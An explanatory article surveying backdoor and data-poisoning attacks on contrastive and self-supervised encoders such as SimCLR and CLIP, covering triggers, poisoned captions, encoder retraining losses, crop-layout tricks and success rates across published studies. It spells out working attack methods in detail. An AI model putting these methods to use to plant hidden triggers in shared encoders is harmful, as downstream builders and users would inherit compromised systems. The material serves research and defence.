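# Backdoor attacks on self-supervised and contrastive encoders: the four categories, how they work and what they cost

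## What is a backdoor in an encoder trained without labels?

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a machine-learning model produce an output chosen by an attacker when the input carries a particular mark, called the trigger. On ordinary inputs, the model works as its users expect. Researchers first built backdoors into classifiers, models that give each input a label such as "stop sign". Since about 2021, they have also built them into encoders, general-purpose networks that learn from images or text without labels and that other people use to build their own classifiers. Because an encoder doesn't output labels, the attacker has to choose a different target.

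An encoder turns an image or text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is often hundreds or thousands long. The individual numbers mean little, but inputs can be compared by how similar their embeddings are. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings drawn as arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) reports an average similarity of 0.22 when an untampered encoder was given 1,024 random images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Images of the same class tend to have similar embeddings, although the encoder never had the class names.

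Few people train a large encoder themselves. OpenAI's CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), learned from 400 million captioned images, and one of its larger versions took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *BackdoorIDS* that such costs push most users towards third-party encoders, often of uncertain origin. The same encoders supply the visual part of large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. One compromised encoder can therefore end up inside many systems whose builders had no part in its training.

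### How an encoder learns without labels

The attacks mostly concern contrastive learning, which pulls the embeddings of matching inputs together and pushes those of other inputs apart. One example is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues at Google introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). SimCLR makes two altered views of each image in a batch by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. Two views of the same image count as a match, or positive pair, and views of the other images in the batch serve as negatives. Each view passes through the encoder and then through a small network called the projection head, whose outputs are used to compute the loss, the quantity that training reduces. After training, engineers discard the head and keep the encoder.

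For a single view, the loss is

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) ]

where s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the view and its partner, each s⁻ is its similarity to one negative, and τ is a fixed number, the temperature. The fraction in the brackets works like a probability: how strongly the similarities single out the true partner from all the candidates.

A batch of two images yields four views, so each view has one partner and two negatives. For example, a view might have a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each negative. Dividing these by a temperature of 0.5, one of the values Chen and colleagues tried, gives 1.8 and 0.2, whose exponentials are about 6.05 and 1.22. The fraction is 6.05 / (6.05 + 1.22 + 1.22), or 0.71, and the loss is about 0.34. If all three similarities were equal, the fraction would be one third and the loss 1.10. If the partner's similarity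 were 0.1 and one negative's were 0.9, the loss would be 1.94. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss. Real batches are far larger. With 8,192 images, each view has 16,382 negatives.

The formula doesn't refer to what an image shows, so the loss falls whenever partners become easier to match, whatever feature is used to match them. Chen and colleagues found that two crops of one photograph usually share their colours, and that colour alone is enough to tell many images apart, so a network can solve the task while learning little about objects. They distort the colours to prevent this. An attacker can exploit the same property of the loss, because a mark added to chosen training images is one more feature that the network can learn to use.

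CLIP replaces the second view with a caption. It trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that an image and its caption land close to each other in a shared embedding space. A batch of N image-caption pairs has N true pairings and N² − N false ones, so each of CLIP's batches of 32,768 had more than a billion false pairings. The loss has the same form as before, and CLIP computes it both for matching images to captions and for matching captions to images, then averages the two. An encoder trained this way is a pair-trained encoder. "Without labels" is a weaker description of CLIP than of SimCLR because, although nobody assigns the images to classes, the captions still describe them, and an attacker who can add captions to the training data can choose what those descriptions say.

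### What people do with a finished encoder

An embedding is of little use on its own, so builders train a downstream classifier to predict a class from it. The simplest kind is a linear probe. The builder leaves the encoder fixed, runs a set of labelled images through it and trains a linear classifier on the resulting embeddings. The classifier has one list of weights per class. It multiplies the embedding by each list, adds up the products and picks the class with the highest total. With a linear probe, the largest SimCLR encoder reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, which matched a standard network trained on labels from the start. Builders can also use a small neural network as the downstream classifier.

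Pair-trained encoders can also be used for zero-shot classification, which needs no labelled images. The user writes a short text for each class, for instance by filling in the template "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder turns each text into an embedding. A new image gets the class whose text embedding is most similar to the image's embedding. CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet this way, without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images.

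The two uses are similar. Radford and colleagues observe that a zero-shot classifier is itself a linear classifier, with the embeddings of the class texts in place of learned weights. Both classifiers use only the image's embedding, so an attacker who controls the embedding controls the prediction.

### From a label to a place in embedding space

The original backdoor attack, introduced in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), relied on labels. The attacker stamps a small trigger on some training images and changes their labels to the one the attacker wants. The classifier learns to associate the trigger with that label, while also learning the correct associations. In the paper's best-known example, a road-sign classifier identifies a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed-limit sign, but its accuracy on ordinary signs stays high.

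A rule of this kind depends on the label it points to. Gu and colleagues also retrained a backdoored classifier of American road signs to recognise Swedish ones. The trigger still did harm, but the effect they measured was an average 25% drop in accuracy, not misclassification as a particular sign chosen by the attacker.

An encoder trained without labels has no target label, so the attacker ties the trigger to a region of embedding space. The attacker picks a target, which can be an image, a caption or some other text representation, and makes every input with the trigger get nearly the same embedding as that target. Feng and colleagues describe the result as a dense area of triggered inputs and liken it to the target label of a supervised backdoor. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) say that the tampered encoder gives almost the same embeddings as a clean one on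 clean inputs, but places triggered inputs inside the cluster of the attacker's chosen class. The backdoor changes the geometry of the representation rather than the boundary of any one classifier. It can therefore carry over to several downstream tasks, as Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026) stress in their review, *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a picture of a ship. The trigger is a small patch, and the attack target is a photograph of a truck. Someone downloads the encoder and trains a linear probe on clean, correctly labelled images, including ships and trucks. The truck images have embeddings in one region, and the probe learns to label that region "truck". The encoder places an ordinary ship image among the other ships, so the probe labels it "ship". When an attacker adds the patch to that image, the encoder places it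 beside the truck photograph, and the probe labels it "truck".

The probe correctly labels truck embeddings as trucks. The error is in the encoder, which the probe's training does not change. Clean training data cannot expose the problem because none of the images carries the patch. Even adding a few correctly labeled ships with the patch would help little if their embeddings nearly coincide with those of trucks, because no linear boundary could reliably separate the two.

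The probe has little room to score the patched ship and the target truck differently. If all embeddings are scaled to length one and these two have a cosine similarity of 0.99, the distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.99), or about 0.14. The probe's margin, its score for "truck" minus its score for "ship", can then differ between the two inputs by at most 0.14 times the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. If the target photograph's margin is larger than that, the probe must also score the patched ship higher as a truck than as a ship.

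Zero-shot classification has no training step and picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the image's. If the attack target is the caption "a photo of a truck", the embedding of a patched ship image lies closer to that caption than to "a photo of a ship", so the classifier labels the ship a truck.

A downstream classifier inherits the backdoor as the attacker intended only if it has a class that matches the target and recognises the target correctly. If the encoder's backdoor targets trucks and the classifier sorts traffic signs, triggered inputs would still cluster together, but the attacker would not have chosen which sign they are classified as. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) uses example images as targets and notes that if the classifier mislabels one of these images, it tends to give triggered inputs the same wrong label.

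One measure of how well a backdoor works is the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs that the classifier assigns to the attacker's class. It needs a baseline, because a classifier built on a clean encoder will also assign some triggered images to that class by accident. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, Jia and colleagues found that a classifier built on a clean encoder assigned 37.5% of the triggered images to the class "one", because "one" is the most common digit there. For a traffic-sign class, the baseline was under 3%. A 40% success rate would therefore be almost no evidence of a working backdoor on SVHN, but considerable evidence of one for the traffic sign.

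The other number is clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The useful comparison is between a classifier built on the backdoored encoder and an identical one built on a clean encoder. (Jia and colleagues call the first classifier's clean accuracy "backdoored accuracy".) A large gap would warn the user, who can check accuracy on ordinary inputs before deploying a model. An attack with a high success rate but poor clean accuracy has damaged the encoder more than it has hidden a backdoor in it.

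### Poisoned data and retrained encoders

An attacker can produce this arrangement of embeddings in different ways, which require different capabilities. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, distinguishes data poisoning, where the attacker controls part of the training data, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the model's parameters.

In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters some training examples, while somebody else collects the data, chooses the settings, trains the encoder and publishes it. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has added or altered. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) explains why a contrastive encoder is harder to poison than a supervised classifier. An attacker can put the wrong label on an image and the supervised classifier will be trained to predict it, but with a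 contrastive encoder the attacker can only try to steer the embedding, and does not control the classifier that later turns the embedding into an answer.

In encoder retraining, the attacker takes a finished encoder, changes its weights until the backdoor is in place, and distributes the altered version. Jia and colleagues consider two possible attackers, a provider who tampers with its own encoder before sharing it and an outsider who republishes a tampered copy of a clean encoder, for instance on GitHub. Both need the encoder's weights, a supply of unlabelled images and at least one image of the target class, but they don't need the data or training process of the eventual downstream classifier. Unlike a data poisoner, this attacker runs the optimisation and can test the result before release.

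Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their attack, which retrains a copy of an encoder, reaches only customers who get the encoder from an untrusted source. Poisoned data, however, can enter a reputable laboratory's training set and put a backdoor in its official release. Checking that a download is the genuine file therefore protects against a tampered copy but not against an encoder that was backdoored before its publisher released it.

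Both kinds of backdoor share much of their technique with targeted poisoning but differ in what they achieve. A targeted poisoner wants the model to misclassify one particular test image. That image needs no trigger or other alteration, but the attacker has to know it before training begins. A backdoor works on any image with the trigger, including images that did not exist when the encoder was trained, but someone must get the trigger into the image. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both training and test data. Carlini and Terzis study both attacks, and it matters which one a figure from their work describes, because changing the answer for a single known image is a much smaller task than installing a rule that holds for every image with a patch.

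The literature does not always distinguish between attackers with different powers. Feng and colleagues describe an attacker who injects a small portion of the training samples, and they present this as the threat model of earlier work. But that work includes BadEncoder, which changes the weights of a finished encoder. Feng and colleagues sort attacks by training data and target into four categories (image-on-image, image-on-pair, text-on-pair and text-on-text), which do not specify whether the attacker can inject training samples or change the weights.

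## What do the four categories distinguish, and which attacks fit none of them?

The first word of each category name gives the attack target, and the last gives the encoder's training data. An image-on-pair attack, for example, makes triggered inputs resemble an image to an encoder trained on image-text pairs. Feng and colleagues use the names to sort attacks that other researchers had already published, and they always write "on". "Image-to-image" and "text-to-text" are variants of image-on-image and text-on-text. "Image-to-image" can mislead because it is also the usual name for software that generates one picture from another, whereas these encoders only produce embeddings.

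The target can be an image or a text, and the training data can be images, text or image-text pairs, which gives six combinations. Only four make sense, because the target needs an embedding in the same space as the triggered inputs. An encoder trained only on images can't embed a caption, and one trained only on text can't embed a photograph. A model trained on pairs embeds images and texts in one shared space, so the attacker can target either, and pairs therefore account for two of the four categories.

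Feng and colleagues cite BadEncoder for both categories with image targets. For image-on-image they also cite *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021), in which the attacker pastes a patch on images from one class and adds them to an unlabelled training set. For text-on-pair they cite Carlini and Terzis, who add patched images with false captions to the training data. For text-on-text they cite *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) and *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021), both of which alter pre-trained language models. The last column of the table comes from the attacks themselves, not from the scheme.

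| Category | Training data | Attack target | Encoder attacked | Trigger | Attack cited | Attacker's access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-on-image | Images | A chosen image | Image encoder | Visual patch | Jia and colleagues (BadEncoder) | Encoder retraining |
| Image-on-image | Images | A category of images | Image encoder | Visual patch | Saha and colleagues | Data poisoning |
| Image-on-pair | Image-text pairs | A chosen image | Image encoder | Visual patch | Jia and colleagues (BadEncoder) | Encoder retraining |
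| Text-on-pair | Image-text pairs | Captions | Image encoder | Visual patch | Carlini and Terzis | Data poisoning |
| Text-on-text | Text | A text or text representation | Text encoder | Text, such as a rare word | Kurita and colleagues; Shen and colleagues | Encoder retraining |

### Text-on-pair attacks have a visual trigger

In a text-on-pair attack, the trigger is a patch on an image, and only the target is text. To make patched images count as trucks, an attacker stamps the same patch on photographs of many different things and gives them captions about trucks. The image encoder learns to place any image with the patch near those captions. The class descriptions later used for zero-shot classification contain no trigger. Feng and colleagues used this method for their own text-on-pair encoders, filling 18 caption templates, such as "a blurry photo of a {}.", with "truck", "one" or "priority".

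Later work on CLIP describes backdoors in the same way. *InverTune* (2025), which proposes a way to remove them, treats them as false alignments between visual triggers and text targets. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) lists patches, blended textures, stickers and typographic cues among the possible triggers. A typographic cue, such as a word written on an object in the photograph, is also a visual trigger because the image encoder receives it as pixels.

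### One category can cover very different attacks

The image-on-image category includes both encoder retraining and data poisoning. Feng and colleagues' threat model assumes injected training samples, but they used the code released for BadEncoder to make all their encoders with image targets, which are 297 of the 333 backdoored encoders in their study. The other 36 are text-on-pair. The study's results are therefore mostly evidence about retrained encoders.

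The two kinds of access can give very different results, even for attacks with the same category name. When Feng and colleagues tried the poisoning attack of Saha and colleagues, its success rate was below 10%. Their retrained BadEncoder-style encoders had rates of at least 99%. The comparison is uneven because they discarded any retrained encoder below 99%, but the gap is still very large.

The category names don't specify the form of the trigger either. Feng and colleagues replaced the patch in BadEncoder with each of two triggers from supervised attacks that alter the whole image. The original and both variants are image-on-image attacks, but on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the attack success rate fell from 99.73% with the patch to 10.23% and 10.02% with the other triggers, about what chance would give. They argue that a supervised attack has a target label to guide the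 training, while an encoder trained without labels needs a distinct feature, such as a patch, to form a strong link with the target.

### Text triggers in pair-trained models

A pair-trained model has two encoders, and a false image-caption pair doesn't determine which one will change. Training can reduce the loss by moving the image's embedding towards the caption's, the caption's towards the image's, or both. Carlini and Terzis wanted to change the image encoder, so they used many different captions, reasoning that it is simpler for the model to change how it embeds the poisoned images than how it embeds every caption. They targeted images because most earlier work had. They report confirming that an attacker can also target the text encoder, but give no figures.

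In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) backdoored Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from written prompts, by changing only its text encoder. In the version they used, CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, which guide a second network as it turns random noise into a picture. The trigger can be a single character, such as a Cyrillic "o" in place of a Latin one, and the target is another prompt. In the paper's first example, a request for boats on a lake produces pictures of the singer Rick Astley.

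This is encoder retraining. The attacker makes two copies of the clean text encoder, keeps one fixed as a reference and trains the other to minimise

loss = −avg cos(E′(w), E(w)) − β · avg cos(E′(v + trigger), E(y))

where E is the fixed copy, E′ is the copy in training, w and v are ordinary texts, y is the target prompt and β sets the weight of the backdoor. The first term keeps the embeddings of ordinary text where they were. The second moves any text with the trigger to the place where the clean encoder puts the target prompt. Nothing in the procedure requires images or the data on which CLIP was trained, only a supply of English text.

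In the main experiment, Struppek and colleagues set β to 0.1 and used 12,800 ordinary texts and 3,200 with the trigger. They made five encoders, each with a different target prompt. Triggered prompts had an average similarity to the target of 0.89, against 0.22 for a clean encoder. On ordinary text, the clean and backdoored embeddings had an average similarity of 0.98. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test images for the ImageNet classes, was 69.24%, against 69.82% for the clean model. When the researchers removed the first term of the loss, similarity to the target rose to 0.99 but accuracy fell to 2.21%, which would make the backdoor easy to notice.

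Adding one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a V100 graphics processor, and one encoder could hold as many as 32 backdoors. Struppek and colleagues also put an encoder with 32 backdoors into an image search engine. They sent it the same query 32 times, changing only the trigger character, and it returned images close to the 32 different target prompts. The attack is therefore not specific to image generators. It is sometimes incomplete, leaving parts of the original prompt visible in some generated pictures.

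The high average similarity on ordinary text can hide damage close to the target. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, repeated the attack with black-and-white photography as the target style. They measured how far the backdoor moved the embeddings of prompts without the trigger, using one minus the cosine similarity between the clean and backdoored versions. On average, the embeddings of 120 prompts that asked for related styles moved 9.43 times as far as those of 120 prompts that used neutral words such as "photo". The ratio was 3.17 when the target was a blurry style and 1.50 when it was a dog. In one case, a prompt without the trigger asked for a black and white photo of a cat and produced a colour picture. A user who asked for the attacker's target style might therefore notice a fault that a general accuracy test would miss.

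Newer image generators often have several text encoders. Stable Diffusion 3 has three, two from CLIP-type models and one, T5-XXL, from a language model trained on text alone. *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested the method of Struppek and colleagues on each encoder and every combination of them. The smallest set of encoders an attacker must alter depends on whether the aim is to replace the whole prompt, an object, a style or an action. Training small add-on matrices, with fewer than 0.2% as many parameters as the encoders, was enough for a successful attack. The four-category scheme would separate the CLIP encoders from T5-XXL by their training data, but an attacker can use the same trigger and the same loss for all three.

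### Poisoned captions can also plant a text trigger

Struppek and colleagues' attacker needs the encoder's weights. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed in *ToxicTextCLIP* that an attacker who can only add image-text pairs to the training data can also plant a text trigger. They paired photographs of boats with captions about other things and added the trigger to every caption. The trigger was either the rare word "zx" or the sentence "Please return high-quality results." Because the captions otherwise have little in common, the trigger best predicts that the matching image will show a boat. Carlini and Terzis's attack does the reverse, using varied images that share a patch.

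Yao and colleagues tested the attack on CLIP models trained from scratch on one million pairs from Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned web images. For the word trigger, they used 20 boat photographs with five captions each, making 100 poisoned pairs, or about 0.01% of the data. They then added the trigger to captions from another dataset and used these as search queries. The table shows how often an image of the target class came first, along with results for a second set of one million pairs from the photo collection YFCC. In the plain version of the attack, they put the trigger into randomly chosen captions, while in the full version they selected and generated captions whose content suited the target.

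| Training data | Trigger | No attack | Plain version | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | Word | 0.38% | 72.13% | 92.66% |
| Conceptual Captions | Sentence | 0.38% | 64.41% | 98.68% |
| YFCC | Word | 0.38% | 50.47% | 70.62% |
| YFCC | Sentence | 0.38% | 67.04% | 79.10% |

Even the plain version worked for at least half of the queries, so the attack doesn't depend on carefully written captions. Clean accuracy on Conceptual Captions hardly changed, at 33.43% without an attack, 32.03% with the word trigger and 34.67% with the sentence. With accuracy this low, the test models were much weaker than OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 times as many pairs. The experiment doesn't directly measure what the attack would do at that scale. The 95.83% success rate in the paper's abstract is for targeted poisoning, where the attack changed the answer for 23 of 24 individual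 images.

The researchers also ran a small test on CLIPDraw, an image generator that relies on CLIP. The prompt "a photo of a cat" followed by the trigger sentence produced an image that scored 86% for "cat" and 14% for "boat" with a clean model, but 0% and 100% with the backdoored model. The test used only one prompt, but it suggests that poisoned captions could affect image generators, as Struppek and colleagues' retrained encoder does.

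Attacks with text triggers fit the four categories badly. Taken literally, the definitions would make Struppek and colleagues' attack text-on-pair, since CLIP learned from pairs and the target is a prompt. Yao and colleagues' attack would be image-on-pair, since the target is a class of images. But Feng and colleagues restrict their threat model to image encoders and state that their detector does not handle text triggers. Applying the categories to these attacks anyway would group a changed letter in a prompt with a patch on a photograph, and a defender who searched the image encoder for a patch would be examining the wrong network.

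Some attacks need two triggers. *BadCLIP++* (2026) mentions earlier work that combines an image patch with a fixed phrase in the text, such as "consider", and notes that having to supply both limits practical use. Yao and colleagues reach the same view and do not test the combination. Such attacks would also have no category of their own, because the categories are named for the target, not for how the trigger enters.

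### Sorting by stage, trigger, domain and objective

Kuniyilh and Machacy sort attacks along four dimensions in their January 2026 review. The first is the stage of the attack, which is either centralised pretraining, where one organisation trains the encoder, or federated training, where several participants train a shared encoder without pooling their data and an attacker can be one of the participants and send harmful updates. The second is the type of trigger, which can be a fixed patch, a change to the meaning of the input, or an association between two kinds of data. The third is the domain, which can be images, image-text pairs, graphs (data about nodes and the links between them) or sensor readings over time. The fourth is the attacker's objective, for which they list misclassification, control of a region of embedding space, and transfer between tasks.

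The review's scheme covers more attacks than Feng and colleagues' scheme. It can classify Yao and colleagues' attack as centralised pretraining on multimodal data, with a trigger in one kind of data that changes its match with the other. It also includes graph and federated attacks, which the four categories leave out. However, its three objectives overlap. A BadEncoder attack has all three, because it controls a region of embedding space to cause misclassification and the effect can transfer between tasks.

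The review's stages don't include encoder retraining, since it belongs to neither a central training run nor a federated one. The review's comparison tables also leave out BadEncoder. They list Carlini and Terzis's attack under vision, although it targeted image-text training, and give it a success rate above 90% without a poisoning rate. Carlini and Terzis report a success rate of about 50% for zero-shot classification when they poisoned 0.01% of the data.

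Feng and colleagues' categories are most useful for examining a finished image encoder, because they indicate what the triggered inputs should cluster around. An image target gives a tighter cluster than a set of differently worded captions. Kuniyilh and Machacy's dimensions are more useful for planning the security of a training project, because they lead the planner to ask who contributes data or updates.

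Neither classification separates attacks that a trusted supplier would prevent from attacks that could reach that supplier's own training data. The first group includes the attacks of Jia and colleagues and of Struppek and colleagues, and the second includes the poisoned pairs of Carlini and Terzis and of Yao and colleagues.

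## How can poisoned images without labels backdoor an image encoder?

An attacker who poisons unlabelled images can change only the pixels, because there are no labels to falsify. The training software then crops, flips and recolours every image before it reaches the encoder.

Even without labels, the attacker controls which images carry the trigger. If all of those images show Rottweilers, the trigger appears only with that breed in the training data. Researchers have found several ways to make an encoder learn this association, but they disagree about why the methods work.

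### A patch on half the pictures of one class

In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha and colleagues tested the simplest version on ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes with about 1,300 training images each. They pasted a coloured square, 50 pixels wide, at a random position on half the images of one class, the target class. This poisoned about 650 images, or 0.5% of the training set. They trained an encoder on this set, fitted a linear probe to clean labelled images and then pasted the square on every validation image. They counted how many images from other classes the probe assigned to the target class (false positives), and repeated the experiment with ten pairs of target class and square.

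Three of their six training methods, MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF, match altered views of an image, as SimCLR does. MoCo v2 keeps a queue of negatives from earlier batches. BYOL uses no negatives and trains one network to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself. MSF also pulls each view towards its nearest neighbours. The other three train the network to put shuffled tiles in order (Jigsaw), work out the angle of a rotated image (RotNet) or fill in hidden parts of an image (MAE).

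The table gives averages over the ten pairs for images with the patch. The last column is the number of false positives divided by 4,950, the number of validation images outside the target class.

| Method | Matches views | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, poisoned encoder | Rate after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | Yes | 23 | 461 | 9% |
| BYOL | Yes | 15 | 1,442 | 29% |
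| MSF | Yes | 13 | 830 | 17% |
| Jigsaw | No | 47 | 58 | 1% |
| RotNet | No | 49 | 63 | 1% |
| MAE | No | 13 | 82 | 2% |

Poisoning did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images, which was 49.9% with a clean MoCo v2 encoder and 50.1% with a poisoned one. When Saha and colleagues trained the probe on ten times as many labelled images, its accuracy rose, but so did the number of false positives, to 606 for MoCo v2 and 1,872 for BYOL. Building a better classifier on a poisoned encoder therefore does not protect the user from the backdoor.

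The counts behind these averages varied widely from one target class to another. With BYOL, they ranged from 289 when the target was a vacuum cleaner to 3,682, or 74% of the images, when it was a gas mask. With MoCo v2, they ranged from 96 to 1,480. Each target class had its own square, so the experiment can't show whether the class or the square caused the variation.

The attack also weakens as fewer images are poisoned. Patching every image of the target class, 1% of the data, raised MoCo v2's false positives to 1,683, or 34% of the images from other classes. At 0.05%, roughly 65 images, the count was almost the same as with a clean encoder, and the researchers give this as the attack's lower limit. They point out that a small share of a very large dataset can still be many images. On the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, they patched every Rottweiler image, 0.1% of the data, and false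 positives rose from 52 to 1,013, or about 2%.

In that larger test, the five classes that gained the most false positives were all dog breeds, including the Rottweiler. The trigger had moved images into a region of the encoder's feature space that several classes share. An attacker can deliberately target such a region. When Saha and colleagues added the trigger to a tenth of the images in each of ten cat classes, five of the ten most common wrong predictions were cats.

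A control experiment shows that the trigger has to appear with a particular kind of image for the attack to work well. The researchers put the patch on 5% of the training images, chosen at random from all classes. Although this was about ten times as many poisoned images as in the main test, accuracy on patched images fell only from 46.6% to 41.7%. The researchers also expected the patch not to favor any particular class.

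### Does the trigger have to appear in both views?

Saha and colleagues attribute their result to the patch's rigid appearance. A dog looks different from one crop to the next, while the patch hardly changes, so an encoder can easily match two views of a poisoned image by detecting the patch. Because the patch occurs only with the target class, the encoder learns it as part of that class's context. At test time, adding the patch to an image is enough to make the encoder represent it like an image of the target class.

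The results for Jigsaw and RotNet are consistent with this account, since neither method matches views. But they are weak evidence, because both encoders were only about 20% accurate on ordinary images, and an encoder that barely recognises the target class can hardly associate a trigger with it. MAE reached 64%, but only after the researchers retrained the whole model on labelled images, which they note might have weakened the backdoor.

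Another possible explanation is that random cropping sometimes cuts the patch out of one view and leaves it in the other. The encoder then has to match a view of a dog with a patch to a view of a dog without one, which might teach it to treat the patch as a sign of the dog. To test this, Saha and colleagues changed the training of MoCo v2 so that the patch appeared in only one view of each poisoned image. The count fell from 461 to 52, not far above the 23 of a clean encoder. They then added other images, from random classes, with the patch in both views, in case the encoder just needed more training to detect it, but the count was still only 47.

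### Putting the object and the trigger in different crops

In *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) built a much stronger attack, CorruptEncoder, by placing the trigger and the target object apart in the same image. It needs as few as three pictures of the target class. The attacker cuts out the object, say a dog, and pastes it on an unrelated background with the trigger beside it. If one random crop contains only the dog and the other only the trigger, the training method treats them as two views of one image and trains the encoder to give them similar embeddings.

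The attacker can't choose the crops but can choose the layout. For square crops with sides of length s, Zhang and colleagues write the probability of the useful split as

p = average over s of p₁(s) · p₂(s)

where p₁ is the chance that a crop lies wholly inside the object, and p₂ is the chance that a crop contains the whole trigger and none of the object. They proved that the object should sit at one end of the background and the trigger in the middle of the remaining space. A numerical search showed that the background should be about twice as long as the object.

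For example, suppose a 100-by-100-pixel object and a 20-by-20 trigger sit on a background 200 pixels wide and 100 high, and each crop is 50 by 50. The top left corner of a crop can fall anywhere in a 150-by-50 area. In a 50-by-50 part of that area, the crop shows only the object, so p₁ is one third. In a 30-by-30 part, it shows the whole trigger and none of the object, so p₂ is 0.12. The product is 0.04, and since the two crops can come in either order, about 8% of the pairs link the object to the trigger. On a background 300 pixels wide, the figure drops to about 3%, because more crops show only background. On one 140 pixels wide, it is zero, because no crop fits beside the object.

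With 650 poisoned images, again 0.5% of an ImageNet-100 training set, CorruptEncoder had attack success rates of 72% to 96% on four downstream tasks. In the same tests, Saha and colleagues' attack had rates of 1% to 14%, and PoisonedEncoder, an earlier attack that combines whole pictures instead of cut-out objects, had rates of 44% to 77%. Zhang and colleagues say the low rate for Saha and colleagues' attack agrees with its published false positives, which they convert to a rate of less than 10%. That figure is right for MoCo v2, the method they mostly used, but not for BYOL or MSF.

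Like BadEncoder, CorruptEncoder fails if the downstream classifier mislabels the attack's reference pictures, which are its few examples of the target class. Zhang and colleagues therefore made CorruptEncoder+. Some of its poisoned images combine a reference picture with another picture of the same class, so that the encoder places the reference closer to the middle of that class. Five extra pictures raised the attack's success rate on one task from 89.9% to 97.8%.

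The findings from the one-view experiment and CorruptEncoder can both be true despite their apparent contradiction, because the encoder has different pairs to match. In Saha and colleagues' test, the view with the patch also showed the dog, so the encoder could match the two views by the dog and ignore the patch. In CorruptEncoder's most useful pairs, the view with the trigger contains no dog, and the encoder can match the pair only by placing the trigger and the dog close together. There may be more than one way for a trigger to become associated with a class.

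To test their mechanism, Zhang and colleagues removed it by training encoders with localized cropping, which takes the second crop from close to the first, so that the two tend to show the same part of a picture. CorruptEncoder's success rate fell from 89.9% to 0.9%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 61.2% to 56.3%. The test is weaker evidence about an attack like Saha and colleagues', where two neighbouring crops could still both contain the patch and the dog.

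### A trigger spread across the whole image

A small patch is a poor trigger if both views need to contain it, because a crop can easily miss it. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, used a trigger that covers the entire picture. An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Their attack, CTRL, strengthens a few of these waves in pictures of the target class, which adds a faint ripple that repeats from edge to edge, so almost any crop contains part of it.

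They explain the effect with a simplified model in which the embedding of a triggered image is a mixture of the clean image's embedding and the trigger's:

f(x with trigger) = (1 − α) f(x) + α f(r)

Here x is the clean image, r is the trigger and α, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share. When training compares two views of such an image, their similarity combines image with image, weighted (1 − α)², trigger with trigger, weighted α², and two comparisons of the image in one view with the trigger in the other, each weighted α(1 − α). With α at 0.3, these weights are 0.49, 0.09 and 0.21. Training increases the total similarity, and the image-trigger comparisons can rise only if the trigger's embedding moves towards those of the target class. This model is rough, since real encoders only approximately mix features in this way.

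The researchers compared CTRL with Saha and colleagues' method, poisoning 1% of the training data and using a smaller patch to suit the smaller images. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and SimSiam is a simpler relative of BYOL. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Training data | Attack | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random patch | 33.2% | 46.2% | 53.1% |
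| CIFAR-10 | CTRL | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random patch | 4.2% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CTRL | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | Random patch | 10.2% | 7.6% | 5.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | CTRL | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |

When Li and colleagues always placed the patch in the lower right corner, where crops often miss it, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to about 11%, close to chance. This supports the view that these attacks need the trigger to appear in both crops.

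CTRL reached its headline success rate of 99% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker made the ripple five times as strong at test time as in the poisoned training images. At equal strength, the rate was 36%. The success rate also fell from 85.3% with a ResNet-18 network to 38.3% with ShuffleNet-V2, although the researchers call the attack insensitive to the type of network.

The backdoor can do harm even when the downstream task doesn't include the attacker's class. Li and colleagues trained an encoder on poisoned CIFAR-100 images and a classifier on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 55.7% on clean images and 20.5% on images with the trigger. When the attacker's class was missing, the classifier tended to assign triggered images to similar classes, so a trigger aimed at trucks might lead to "bus" or "train".

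### Why the trigger must not be too strong

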